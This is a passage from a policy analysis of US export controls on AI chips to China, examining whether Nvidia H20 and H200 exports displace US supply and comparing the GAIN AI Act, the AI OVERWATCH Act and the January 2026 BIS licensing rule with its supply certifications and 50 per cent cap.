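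It is less clear that Nvidia's US customers were the ones waiting. If Nvidia had lacked only wafers, it could have kept its booking and switched to Blackwell chips, which use a closely related process. Instead, it reportedly gave up the capacity, and TSMC used it for other customers. Those customers could equally have been US designers of AI chips or phone companies.

One possible reason is that Nvidia had no use for more wafers at the time. Suppose it has enough memory and packaging for 900 Blackwell chips a month, and enough wafers for those 900 plus 300 H20s. If the government bans the H20, the spare wafers cannot raise Blackwell output above 900, so Nvidia does better to cancel them. In that case, the H20 had not been displacing Blackwell chips. The reports do not cover whether Nvidia also gave up packaging capacity, which would be more informative because packaging was scarcer.

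The nine months that Huang gave for a restart could be an ordinary lead time for a product whose suppliers had all stopped work, rather than a sign of a queue at TSMC. His figure is roughly 23 weeks longer than Epoch AI's estimate of production time, which is about 16 weeks, but he was talking about the entire supply chain. On the August call, an analyst at Cantor Fitzgerald put the time from starting a wafer to delivering a finished rack of Nvidia's newer chips at 12 months.

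### What the unsold chips show

Nvidia was free to sell its leftover H20s in the United States. If American companies had been desperate for any Nvidia chip, as Ellison's story might suggest, they would probably have bought them. But in May Kress said that the H20 had no market outside China, and Huang described the stock as inventory that "cannot be sold or repurposed". In April, according to Mobile World Live, the outside analyst Richard Windsor also thought Nvidia was unlikely to sell the H20 elsewhere, because it had only about 14 per cent of the computing throughput of Nvidia's high-end chip.

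Between late April and late July 2025, Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a single customer outside China. This is only about 6 per cent of the $10.5 billion of Chinese sales that Nvidia said it had lost over two quarters. The sale shows that a chip designed for one market can be sold in another, but Nvidia did not name the buyer or its country, so we can't conclude that a US company wanted the chips. Allen describes the H20 as specialised for inference (running finished AI models), which may explain why the customer wanted it despite its low speed.

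The price may not have been especially low. The sale allowed Nvidia to reverse $180 million of its earlier charge. If Nvidia had written off the full cost of those chips, they cost about $180 million to make and sold for 3.6 times that amount, a margin close to the company's average. If it had written off only part of the cost, the margin was lower.

There is therefore little sign of inventory diversion for finished H20s. Sending most of them to China would have deprived hardly any other buyers. By contrast, US companies could readily use the H200s that Nvidia later built for Chinese customers.

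A finished H20 may be worth little to a US buyer, but the packaging capacity used to make it might have gone into an H100 instead. The H20 write-off therefore doesn't show what else Nvidia could have made with that capacity.

The final charge was $1 billion, or 18 per cent, below the original estimate. Kress said this was because Nvidia had been able to reuse certain materials. In July the stock still included chips awaiting packaging as well as finished ones, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Won't Restart China H20 AI Chip Production, Says Report*. Nvidia had already used wafers to make the unpackaged chips, but it could still decide whether to use packaging capacity on them.

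## The GAIN AI Act and other bills giving US buyers priority

On 2 September 2025, Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed adding their GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence) to the annual defence bill. The Act would have let US buyers purchase AI chips before they went to China, and would have blocked a sale to China if US orders were overdue. Before each sale to China, sellers would have had to certify something similar to Nvidia's claim that same day that its H20 sales were not reducing the supply of its other chips. The Act never became law, but BIS borrowed from it for its export rule of January 2026.

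The Act had two main versions. The Senate amendment appears in the Congressional Record as the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). On 31 October, Representatives John Moolenaar, a Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, introduced a more detailed House version, also called the *GAIN AI Act of 2025*.

### Chips and countries covered

US export rules measure computing speed by total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The H200's TPP is about 1,980 × 8, or roughly 15,800. The Senate amendment covered chips with either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a minimum density of computing power, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and twice that density. It also covered slower chips with fast memory or fast connections to other chips, a description that fits the H20. The sponsors wanted BIS to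 refuse all licences for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, but they put this in a non-binding statement of policy.

Sellers had to give US buyers priority only over customers in certain countries. The Senate version covered countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo, such as China, and countries that hosted or planned to host a military or intelligence facility linked to an embargoed country. The House version used existing US lists of restricted countries. It also covered companies elsewhere whose parent was headquartered in a listed country, and exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres.

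### What a seller had to certify

The Senate version gave US buyers a right of first refusal. A seller that had decided to sell to China had to announce the terms first, including price and quantity. US buyers then had at least 15 business days to ask for some or all of the chips on the same terms, and the seller had to choose them over the Chinese customer. A university that wanted 50 chips could have bought them at the price agreed for a Chinese order of thousands, because a buyer could reduce the quantity without changing the other terms.

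The House version required a US buyer to take "material steps" towards completing the purchase within 15 business days, so a company could not hold up an export just by expressing interest. If several US buyers wanted the same chips, no federal official could choose between them.

Besides offering the chips to US buyers, the seller had to certify that it had no backlog of US requests for the same or a comparable chip, and that it did not foresee the export causing such a backlog or reducing production capacity for US buyers. BIS had to reject any application without the certification.

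The Senate version left BIS to work out how to measure a backlog. The House bill counted a US request only if the seller could not fill it within standard production and delivery times and the buyer had documented it in a purchase order, a contract or a formal request stating quantity, price and delivery time. This definition sensibly leaves out orders that are on schedule, but it also leaves out customers who never placed a formal order because the seller had told them it was sold out.

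Finally, the seller had to certify that it was not giving foreign buyers better prices or terms than US buyers. Neither version settled which US price to compare against. If a large cloud company pays $25,000 for a chip and a start-up pays $32,000, a Chinese buyer paying $28,000 gets a worse price than the cloud company but a better one than the start-up.

### An export order while US buyers are waiting

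Suppose a seller has 500 finished chips of an older model, and a Chinese company offers $20,000 each for them. The seller also makes 100 chips a week of a newer model, with a standard delivery time of 16 weeks. US customers have just placed purchase orders for 2,000 of the newer chips. The seller can deliver 1,600 of them on time, and the other 400 will be late. Under the House version, the export would go through these steps:

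1. The seller announces the planned sale and gives US buyers at least 15 days to inquire.
2. A US university asks for 100 of the older chips at $20,000 each and signs a contract within 15 business days. The seller must let it have them, which leaves 400 for China.
3. The seller checks for a backlog. If the older and newer models are comparable, the 400 late orders are a backlog, and the seller cannot export any of the older chips.
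4. If the models are not comparable, the seller considers future supply and prices. The older chips already exist, so exporting them takes up no production capacity. If its prices are also fair, the seller can sign the certification and apply for a licence.

The outcome depends on the meaning of "comparable", which neither version defined. Under a broad reading, a seller could not export 400 chips that no US buyer wants until it had cleared its backlog of orders for a different model.

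### Why priority is different from displacement

Blocking that sale would not bring the late customers their chips any sooner, so the export would not have taken any chips from them. A priority rule only sets the order in which a seller serves its customers. Officials can apply it using order books, prices and delivery dates. To test for diversion, they must also estimate what US buyers would have received without the export.

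A priority rule can also miss displacement. Suppose a seller has enough memory for 1,000 chips and uses a fifth of it to make slow chips for China. US buyers don't use their right of first refusal because they don't want the slow chips. They would have bought 200 more fast chips, but they haven't placed formal orders because the seller told them it had none left. The seller has no backlog and has offered its export chips to US buyers, yet the exports leave those buyers with 200 fewer fast chips. Production of the H20 may have reduced the supply of faster Nvidia chips in this way in 2024.

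The clause about future supply made part of the Act a diversion test and could have caught such cases. The Senate version referred to capacity for making "the circuit or product" for US buyers, meaning the export chip itself. Read literally, this would have missed H20s that displaced H100s, unless they also caused a backlog of orders for a comparable chip. The broader House version applied to production lines that made any covered chip for US buyers, and to effects over the 12 months after the export.

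The House version also tied the seller's forecast to material information the seller already had, including its statements to investors. A company that had told shareholders it could not meet US demand would have struggled to certify to BIS that an export using the same production lines would do no harm.

Neither version required a seller that lost a Chinese sale to give the capacity to a US buyer. The seller could have sold the chips to a customer in Japan instead.

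### The arguments for and against

The sponsors made essentially the same argument as Allen. In the amendment's findings, they wrote that demand for advanced AI chips "far exceeds the supply", that Americans had to wait many months for the latest chips, and that production for countries such as China was using capacity that would otherwise serve US buyers. They gave no figures, but Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supported the Act, said Nvidia's Blackwell chips were booked about 12 months ahead in late 2024, according to a statement quoted in Cointelegraph's *US Senate passes GAIN Act prioritizing domestic AI and HPC chip sales*.

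Twelve months is about three times the normal production time, so US buyers probably faced a queue. But Blackwell was new and Nvidia was still increasing production, which could explain much of the wait. Cancelling the H20, which shared few scarce inputs with Blackwell, probably wouldn't have shortened the queue much.

The B30A, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia was developing for China, was a better example for the supporters. It was more powerful than the H20 and the H100, according to MacKenzie's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*. Because it was a Blackwell chip, it would probably have competed much more directly for the inputs needed to make the chips that US companies were waiting for.

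Microsoft supported the Act, according to *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it*. As a large buyer of AI chips, it stood to gain from priority, and in January 2026 its executives said that "customer demand continues to exceed our supply", as IFP noted. The House version would also have benefited large cloud companies by letting "trusted" US companies send chips to their own data centres in most countries without a licence, as long as they did not put most of their computing power abroad.

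Nvidia said that the Act addressed a problem that did not exist. If so, Nvidia could have signed the certification, but the Act would still have done more than delay each sale by a few weeks. A single late US order for a comparable chip could have blocked an export even if the export had not caused the delay. Nvidia would also have had to disclose the terms of its sales where rivals such as AMD could read them, and Chinese customers could not have relied on an order until US buyers had declined it.

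But Nvidia's claim is hard to accept in full. According to IFP, Huang told investors in November 2025 that Blackwell sales were "off the charts" and that AI chips in the cloud were sold out. His remarks are evidence of a shortage, but they do not show that sales to China caused it.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, also opposed the Act. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, from CSIS, the think tank where Allen works, argued that the Act would revive key features of the Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's system for licensing AI chip exports worldwide. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in 2025 before companies had to comply. The comparison fits the Senate version better, because its licence requirement covered every country outside three lists made up mostly of US allies and partners. Its priority rule applied to far fewer countries.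 The House version required new licences only for buyers linked to the listed countries and relaxed the rules for trusted US companies elsewhere.

The White House opposed the Act for a different reason, and its AI adviser, David Sacks, urged Republican senators to drop it. According to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), the administration feared that the Act would undermine a strategy of flooding global markets with US technology and conflict with recent deals on chip sales to China. This objection could hold even if exports did displace US supply, because it rests on the value of foreign sales. If the sponsors were right about the shortage, Nvidia would lose little revenue at first, since someone else would buy the chips. It would lose revenue later if Chinese customers switched permanently to Huawei, or if Nvidia booked less capacity because it expected fewer sales.

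### How the GAIN AI Act failed

The Senate passed the defence bill, which included the Act, by 77 votes to 20 on 9 October 2025, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The margin is weak evidence of support for the Act because senators were voting on the whole bill. Better evidence is that six senators, three from each party, reintroduced the Act in November as a separate bill, *S. 3150* (U.S. Congress, 2025).

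The House had passed its own defence bill without the Act, so the two chambers had to negotiate whether to include it. The final bill left it out.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act and the 2026 defence bill

On 18 December 2025, Representative Brian Mast and six other Republicans introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025). The bill would give US buyers no right of first refusal and would move the duty to certify from the seller to the government. At least 30 days before approving a licence for China or another listed country, BIS would have to send two congressional committees the application, a certification about US supply and the analysis behind it. Congress could then block the sale by passing a joint resolution.

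BIS would have to certify that the licence would not "adversely impact the availability" of AI chips for US buyers, which is a test for diversion. It would also have to certify that the supply of the main components, "such as high-bandwidth memory", was sufficient to meet all US demand. Naming memory improved on the GAIN AI Act's reference to production lines, because memory is often the input that limits chip production.

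Meeting all US demand is a much harder condition to satisfy. If US companies wanted 1,000 memory stacks and could get only 990, BIS could not approve any exports, however few stacks the exported chips used. The bill did not specify a price or a period for measuring demand. With memory as scarce as it was in 2026, the condition would have been almost equivalent to a ban.

Mast removed that condition from the version he proposed for the 2027 defence bill, which the House Rules Committee published in June as *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). BIS would still have to certify that a licence would not harm the availability of chips and their main components for US buyers, but this would now be part of a broader certification about the defence industry. The table compares the four texts.

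| Bill | Who certifies | First refusal for US buyers | Existing shortage that blocks exports | Effect of the export that blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN, Senate version (September 2025) | Seller | Yes | Backlog for the same or a comparable chip | Foreseeable backlog, or less capacity for the same chip |
| GAIN, House version (October 2025) | Seller | Yes | Same, with "backlog" defined | Foreseeable backlog, or less capacity for any covered chip, within 12 months |
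| OVERWATCH, as introduced (December 2025) | Government | No | Too few components for all US demand | Fewer chips available to US buyers |
| OVERWATCH, revised (June 2026) | Government | No | None | Fewer chips or components available to US buyers |

The June version would also ban exports of the strongest chips, including any with a TPP of 21,000 or more. That would cover the B200, at about 36,000, but not the H200, at about 15,800. For weaker chips, BIS would have to cancel existing licences and refuse new ones until two weeks after the Commerce Department sent Congress a strategy for AI competition with China. After that, BIS could approve H200 sales if it could make the certifications.

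In early December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the AI OVERWATCH Act and two other bills to the defence bill. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Of the other two bills, the Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips to prevent smuggling, and the MATCH Act would press US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

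Congressional leaders released the negotiated text on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports McGuire as saying that the text would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The report also describes new powers for Congress over chip exports, but does not mention whether the supply certification survived the negotiations. The House could vote on the bill that week, and Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days, according to *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which summarised a Bloomberg report.

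## The January 2026 US export rule and its supply certification

Weeks after Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a similar supply certification on its own authority. Its rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January 2026 without a public comment period.

### Which exports qualify

BIS previously reviewed applications to sell chips as powerful as the H200 to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse them. The rule replaces this with case-by-case review for chips that are already on sale in the United States and have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's closest equivalent, the MI325X, meet these limits, but the B200 does not.

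To qualify, an applicant must provide the nine-part certification in paragraph (dd)(1). Most parts concern security, such as keeping the chips from military users, but three concern supply. In part (i), the applicant reports how many of the chips it has shipped for use in the United States. In part (ii), it makes two promises about US supply. Part (iii) caps exports at 50 per cent of US shipments. An application without the certification remains subject to the presumption of denial, and BIS can still refuse an application that includes it.

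The new policy covers only exports from the United States. Chips made abroad must therefore enter the country first and incur a 25 per cent tariff, according to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. President Trump asked for a quarter of the revenue when he announced the H200 exception. The tariff may be a way to collect it, because US law does not let BIS charge for licences.

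### Two promises about US supply

The first promise is that the applicant will not fill an export order if doing so would cause "any delay" to a US order. The second is that the export will not divert foundry capacity that "would otherwise be used" to make certain chips for US users. The promises differ in whose production they cover and whom they protect.

| | No delay to US orders | No diversion of foundry capacity |
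|---|---|---|
| Whose supply | The applicant's own | Any foundry's, anywhere in the world |
| Which chips | Any of the applicant's "advanced-node integrated circuits" | Chips made on a similar or more advanced process, whoever designed them |
| Which buyers | Customers in the United States with existing or new orders | End users in the United States |
| What breaks it | Shipping an export order that delays a US order | Making export chips with capacity that would have served US users |

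Both promises cover much more than AI chips. US export regulations define advanced-node integrated circuits by how they are made, and include logic chips made on a 16/14nm or newer process and the denser kinds of memory. IFP notes that phone chips, gaming chips and server processors therefore count. H200 production could break the second promise by taking capacity from Apple's phone chips, if Americans would have bought the phones.

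The wording about location is less clear. The first promise protects orders from customers in the United States "for end use in the United States", so it leaves out chips that a US company installs in a data centre abroad. IFP thinks such chips may still count if they serve US users remotely. The second promise fits that view better because it refers to end users in the United States, not to where the chips are.

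Lawyers have read the first promise in two ways. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* applies it to orders for any of the applicant's advanced-node chips. An article in The Computer & Internet Lawyer, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), applies it only to orders for the product the applicant wants to export. The words "any of its" in the rule support Baker McKenzie's broader reading. The narrower reading is closer to the one-sentence summary at the top of the rule, which mentions only "sufficient supply of this product".

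On the narrow reading, Nvidia can satisfy the first promise if it has a stock of H200s that US customers do not want. On the broad reading, it must also consider whether the exports would delay its Blackwell and Rubin chips, which US customers were already waiting for.

Even on the broad reading, the rule blocks an export only if the export causes a delay. Under the GAIN AI Act, a backlog alone would have been enough to block it. The rule is therefore a more accurate test of diversion than the Act's backlog clause, but it is harder to apply.

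The first promise covers new orders, so it still binds the exporter after BIS grants a licence. Suppose BIS approves the export of 50,000 chips in March and the exporter ships 20,000. In June a US company orders the same chip, and the exporter cannot supply both customers on time. The exporter must then hold back the remaining exports. BIS would have to check deliveries for as long as the licence was in use, not just when it reviewed the application.

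### What the text leaves open

The first promise allows for "normal lead times" without defining them. Suppose a chip takes 16 weeks to make, a queue has lengthened the wait to 40 weeks, and an export order would add two more. If 16 weeks is normal, the export delays US customers. If normal means whatever the seller currently quotes, the seller can tell new customers to expect a 42-week wait, deliver on the promised date and report no delay. IFP suggests asking applicants for their delivery times over the past 24 months. That would show whether waits had recently grown, but in a shortage that has lasted more than two years, even the oldest figures would include time spent in a queue.

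It is also unclear whether the second promise covers memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron mostly make memory of their own design, so in ordinary usage their factories are not foundries. But memory dies are integrated circuits, and the press release announcing the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), refers more broadly to "global semiconductor production capacity". It is similarly unclear whether the promise covers packaging. TSMC's CoWoS lines probably count because TSMC is a foundry, but Amkor's lines may not, because Amkor only packages and tests chips.

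If memory doesn't count, the rule has a large gap. Google's TPU v7, an AI chip that Google uses in its own data centres, takes the same 8-Hi memory stacks as the H200, according to IFP. If Nvidia outbid Google for those stacks to make H200s for China, Google would have fewer chips. Nvidia could still keep the first promise, because none of its own US customers would necessarily wait longer, and the second would not apply unless the export also took scarce foundry capacity. If Nvidia instead took the stacks from its own B200s, the first promise would protect the US customers waiting for them, at least on the broad reading.

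Applicants must provide "necessary supporting data", but the rule does not specify what data would be enough. They can also promise to send the certification later, as long as BIS receives it before the export, so BIS could approve a licence before seeing any evidence about supply. BIS's paperwork estimate suggests that it did not expect much evidence. It predicted 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of work for applicants in total. That is about 17 minutes per application, which is too little time to document a company's order book and its suppliers' spare capacity. The estimate is weak evidence, though, because agencies often carry over such figures from standard forms.

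Another gap is that the second promise, read literally, does not cover chips finished before the application, even if the applicant built them for China during a shortage. The promise is in the future tense (capacity "will not be diverted"), so a company could make the chips first and apply afterwards. IFP wants BIS to examine any H200 made after the rule came out, which would prevent this, although the rule's wording does not clearly require BIS to do so.

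Unlike the GAIN AI Act, the rule has no clause on fair prices, so it is narrower than IFP's test for inventory diversion, which includes US customers who would have bought at the price offered to China. The rule's first promise protects only orders, and a start-up that cannot afford a chip at the US price has probably not ordered one. IFP argues that BIS should compare the prices anyway, since the stock is not really available to a US buyer who faces a higher price.

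Finally, the rule protects only US supply. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), criticises this because the US government is also trying to sell American AI technology to allies. Nvidia could make a Japanese customer wait in order to fill a Chinese order, and it would break neither promise. The rule gives sellers a reason to do this, because delaying an ally's order is one way to keep a US order on time.

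### The 50 per cent cap

The cap limits how much computing power, measured as total processing performance (TPP), a company may export to China and Macau. For the chips in an application, that amount may not exceed half of the total TPP shipped for use in the United States between the first commercial US shipment and the application date.

The introduction to the rule describes the cap in terms of "product shipped" instead, and Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) concludes that applicants may count either units or performance. For a single model the two methods give the same answer, because every chip has the same TPP. They differ only if BIS lets a company combine models. Suppose a company has sold 100 chips with a TPP of 15,000 and 100 with a TPP of 3,000 in the United States. It could export 100 of the faster chips if it counted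 units, but only 60 if it counted TPP.

Nvidia does not publish its H200 sales, so outsiders have to estimate the limit:

*export cap = ½ × H200s sold worldwide × share used in the United States*

| Estimate | H200s sold worldwide | Share used in the United States | Export cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP | About 2.1 million | 75% | 787,500 |
| CNAS | 2 million | 85% | 850,000 |
| McGuire | 2 million | Treats all as US sales | About 1 million |

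The first two estimates both start from Epoch AI's figure of 4.3 million combined H100 and H200 sales by the end of 2025, and both think tanks assumed that about half were H200s. IFP then applied the US share of the world's AI computing power, roughly 75 per cent. CNAS began with a nearly identical share, 74.4 per cent, but removed China from the total. That left the United States with 74.4 of the remaining 85.9 percentage points, or about 87 per cent, which CNAS treated as roughly 85.

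CNAS's adjustment makes sense because Nvidia could not legally sell H200s to China in those years. McGuire's estimate of one million, in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, is probably too high for the H200 alone, because McGuire treats as US sales what the other two sources treat as worldwide sales.

The number of H200s among the 4.3 million chips is a larger source of uncertainty than the US share. Raising the US share by ten percentage points adds about 100,000 chips to the cap, while raising the H200's share of the 4.3 million from 50 to 60 per cent adds about 180,000 on CNAS's assumptions. BIS should not face this uncertainty, because applicants must report their actual US shipments.

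Totals also depend on which chips they include. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, gives a limit of 900,000. The figure comes from CNAS, which added the MI325X to the H200s by converting it into H200s of equal computing power. McGuire notes that the rule might also allow about a million H100s, which are no faster than the H200. CNAS calculates that all the newly eligible chips together would equal 2.3 million H200s, but expects the government to approve only the H200 and MI325X, because the new tariff applies only to them.

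The cap rises as US customers buy more of the same chip. IFP expects little further growth in the cap, citing recorded sales of only 23,000 H100s and H200s worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, as customers moved to Blackwell. IAPS's forecast that the cap would at first grow by 150,000 chips a quarter looks far too high, since it would require 300,000 new US sales each quarter.

The cap is based on past sales, so it does not measure diversion. If US customers bought 1,000 chips of an old model in 2024, the seller may export 500 in 2026, even if making them uses memory needed for 500 newer chips that Americans want. If the seller has 800 old chips in a warehouse that no other buyer wants, exporting them all would displace nothing but would exceed the cap. The cap does limit how much supply exports could displace, and officials can use shipping records to check compliance, which they cannot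 do for the two promises.

### Whether BIS can check the promises

McGuire, a former US official, argues that the rule would probably block most or all exports if BIS applied it faithfully, and would address none of the concerns behind export controls if BIS applied it loosely. He points to severe supply-chain shortages, especially of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), whose output manufacturers cannot quickly increase. CNAS also finds the promises hard to believe given these shortages. It notes that TSMC's chief executive had described advanced capacity as "about three times short" of demand, and that Micron could meet only 50 to 66 per cent of its main customers' demand for memory.

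These shortages are good evidence against allowing new production for China, but weak evidence against exporting finished chips. The rule, if read faithfully, could therefore allow substantial exports from stock while blocking most new production.

McGuire's second objection is that the Commerce Department would find it difficult or impossible to prove that a certification was knowingly false. Proof would be especially hard for the second promise, which covers factories the applicant does not control. Nvidia could honestly but wrongly believe that nobody in the United States would have used TSMC's capacity. But BIS needs proof of a lie only to punish an exporter. It can refuse a licence simply because it finds the evidence unconvincing, since the rule leaves approval to its judgement. Exporters may also be more cautious than McGuire expects. ArentFox Schiff warned its clients about "certification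 risk" and wondered which companies would have the courage to apply.

IAPS argues that BIS has no way to check whether exports delay anyone unless a US company complains and can link its delay to an export. A delayed company has a reason to complain, but it may hesitate if it depends on Nvidia for its next delivery. The problem is worse for foundry capacity, because BIS cannot see foundries' order books and foundries have no incentive to report whose orders they moved. IAPS adds that BIS might be under political pressure to approve sales.

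IFP's answer relies on a sentence in the rule under which BIS "will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of a certification, "using any methods it deems appropriate". This lets BIS go directly to TSMC and the memory makers. IFP has drafted questions for them and for applicants, of which these are the most important:

| Who answers | What BIS would ask | What it could learn |
|---|---|---|
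| Applicant | Stock, current orders, and delivery times over the past 24 months | Whether US customers are waiting longer than before |
| Applicant | Prices offered to US and Chinese customers, and inquiries over the past six months | Whether a US buyer would take the chips at the Chinese price |
| TSMC | How full the relevant logic and packaging lines are, and how far demand exceeds capacity | Whether these inputs are scarce |
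| TSMC | Whether other US customers would want the capacity | Whether Americans are among those waiting |
| TSMC | Whether the order would delay converting lines to newer processes | Whether the export could reduce supply later |
| Memory makers | Whether they have committed the next 12 months' output, and what share of demand they can meet | Whether memory is scarce |

Suppliers' answers to these questions would give BIS much better evidence than the applicant's word. The rule does not require suppliers to answer, but BIS has some leverage over them. The United States was able to force TSMC to drop Huawei in 2020 because TSMC depends on US equipment.

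IFP's question about who else wants the capacity is not enough, because in a shortage TSMC could almost always reply that some US customer would like more wafers, even if the wafers would go to a Taiwanese phone-chip designer. BIS should ask which customers would receive the capacity, in what order and for which products. It would then have to ask those customers where they planned to use the chips, because TSMC may not know.

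Even with better information, some cases would remain uncertain, and the outcome may depend on who bears the burden of proof. CNAS wants exporters to bear a significant share of it. IFP suggests that when an applicant cannot provide information, BIS should consider counting the gap against approval. BIS's press release also puts the burden on applicants, who "must demonstrate" that exports will not reduce the capacity available to US customers. Under that standard, Nvidia would have to show that its H200 production did not reduce that capacity, which would have been very difficult in early 2026.

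### How BIS has applied the rule

BIS seems to have published no method for the supply test since January 2026. Its 31 May guidance dealt with sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China (Rosenbaum and Levitt, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). BIS tightened its controls again in November, but the main changes concerned remote access to chips, sales to several other countries and checks on chip designers (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

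The best evidence of how BIS has used the rule comes from licence records that Representative Mast, the sponsor of the AI OVERWATCH Act, released on 19 November 2026. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS issued the approvals between December 2025 and May 2026, so some may predate the rule. An approval only permits a sale, and Nvidia delivered few of the chips.

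The total is within IFP's estimated limit of 817,000 to one million for the H200 and MI325X combined, but the split between the two companies is puzzling. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists four AMD licences for 75,000 chips each. IFP estimated that AMD could export only about 29,600 MI325Xs under the cap, so each licence was for more than twice that estimate. AMD would have had to sell 600,000 in the US to export all 300,000, whereas Epoch AI estimated worldwide sales of 79,200.

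Several explanations are possible. Some of the licences may have covered other AMD chips, or Epoch AI may have missed many sales. BIS may also have expected AMD to stop shipping when it reached the cap, whatever the licences allowed. If none of these is true, BIS did not enforce the cap, although it is the easiest of the supply conditions to check.

Of the nine licences that EconoTimes itemises, seven were for exactly 75,000 chips, three from Nvidia and four from AMD. If BIS had set these quantities by assessing each company's supply, the figures would probably differ, because the two companies have different stocks, suppliers and US customers. A standard limit for each Chinese buyer seems more likely, though BIS could have applied the supply test separately.

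The Commerce Department told Reuters that it based its H200 licensing on the January rule, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). In the same report, McGuire questioned whether officials had done any serious national security review, because over 30 per cent of the approved chips were for companies that the Pentagon links to China's military. In The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. McGuire's criticism concerns the buyers, not US supply, but a rushed review could have affected both.

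## H200 chips already made: stock, prices and deliveries

When President Trump announced the H200 exception in December 2025, Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock. Because these chips were already finished, keeping them out of China could only leave more H200s for other buyers. Exporting them therefore diverts supply from the US only if a US customer would have bought them at the price offered to China. IFP judged in March 2026 that public evidence of such diversion was weak.

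### Falling sales and rising rents

By late 2025 few customers were buying Hopper chips. IFP cites recorded worldwide sales of 791,000 H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024, 127,000 a year later and 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia said in September that it could fill every order for these chips without delay, and it ended the year with a large stock, so a shortage does not explain the fall. At the final quarter's rate of sales, 700,000 chips would have lasted more than seven years. IFP reads the worldwide figures as a sign of weak US demand because most AI chips go to the United States.

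In the rental market, by contrast, the median hourly rate for an H200 across 28 cloud providers rose from about $3.20 at the end of 2024 to about $4.00 a year later, although rents for an ageing chip normally fall. In February 2026 Nvidia executives said that Hopper chips, and many from the older Ampere generation, were sold out in the cloud. IFP treats the rates only as a rough guide to demand, because they also depend on cloud providers' profit margins and on competition between them.

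Strong demand for rentals did not mean strong demand for new chips, just as it had not in September 2025. A buyer must find power and a building, then earn back the chip's cost over several years, during which faster chips will come out.

The rental rate alone makes buying a chip look more profitable than it is. At $4.00 an hour, a chip in constant use would bring in $27,000 in a little over nine months. But the chip also needs a server, networking and electricity, and large customers on long contracts usually pay less than the hourly rate. A cloud company with limited power must also choose which chips to run.

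Suppose a company has enough power for either 1,000 H200s or 700 B200s, and will use whichever it installs until four years from now. At the speeds given earlier, 700 B200s do the work of about 1,590 H200s. H200s installed today would do more work over the four years only if the B200s took more than about 18 months to arrive. A company facing a 12-month queue for B200s would therefore do better to wait, even if its customers were competing to rent the H200s it already had.

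Demand for the H200 stock could rise again if the wait for newer chips grew long enough. Nvidia's supply fell short of its customers' forecasts in August 2026, so by then some US companies may have wanted H200s that they had passed over in 2025. IFP's sales and rental figures end in December 2025, so they don't show whether this happened.

### The price offered to China

Chinese customers reportedly ordered H200s at around $27,000 each, while online prices in the United States were roughly $30,000 to $34,000. But according to IFP's industry sources, some customers could buy H200s for as little as $17,000 to $19,000. The Chinese price was at least 40 per cent higher than that.

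These differences narrow down who could have lost out. A large cloud company that chose not to buy H200s at $19,000 is very unlikely to have wanted them at $27,000. Start-ups, universities and smaller cloud companies that faced something close to the online price are more likely to have lost out. Even for them the comparison is imperfect, because the Chinese price applied to very large orders and the online price to small ones, so the lower Chinese price could reflect a bulk discount rather than favouritism towards China.

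IFP multiplies the gap between the Chinese and online prices by 950,000 chips, its estimate of Nvidia's peak stock, and gets about $3 billion to $7 billion. US buyers would have saved that much only if they had otherwise bought the entire stock at online prices, which the sales figures make very unlikely.

Nvidia had a financial reason to prefer American buyers. It had agreed to give the US government a quarter of its revenue from H200 sales to China, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026). If that share came out of the $27,000 price, Nvidia kept about $20,000 a chip and would have earned more from an American who paid $22,000. But it may not have wanted to offer that price, because customers paying $32,000 would have asked for it too. The unsold stock shows that few Americans wanted more H200s at Nvidia's existing prices, but not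 how many would have bought them at $22,000.

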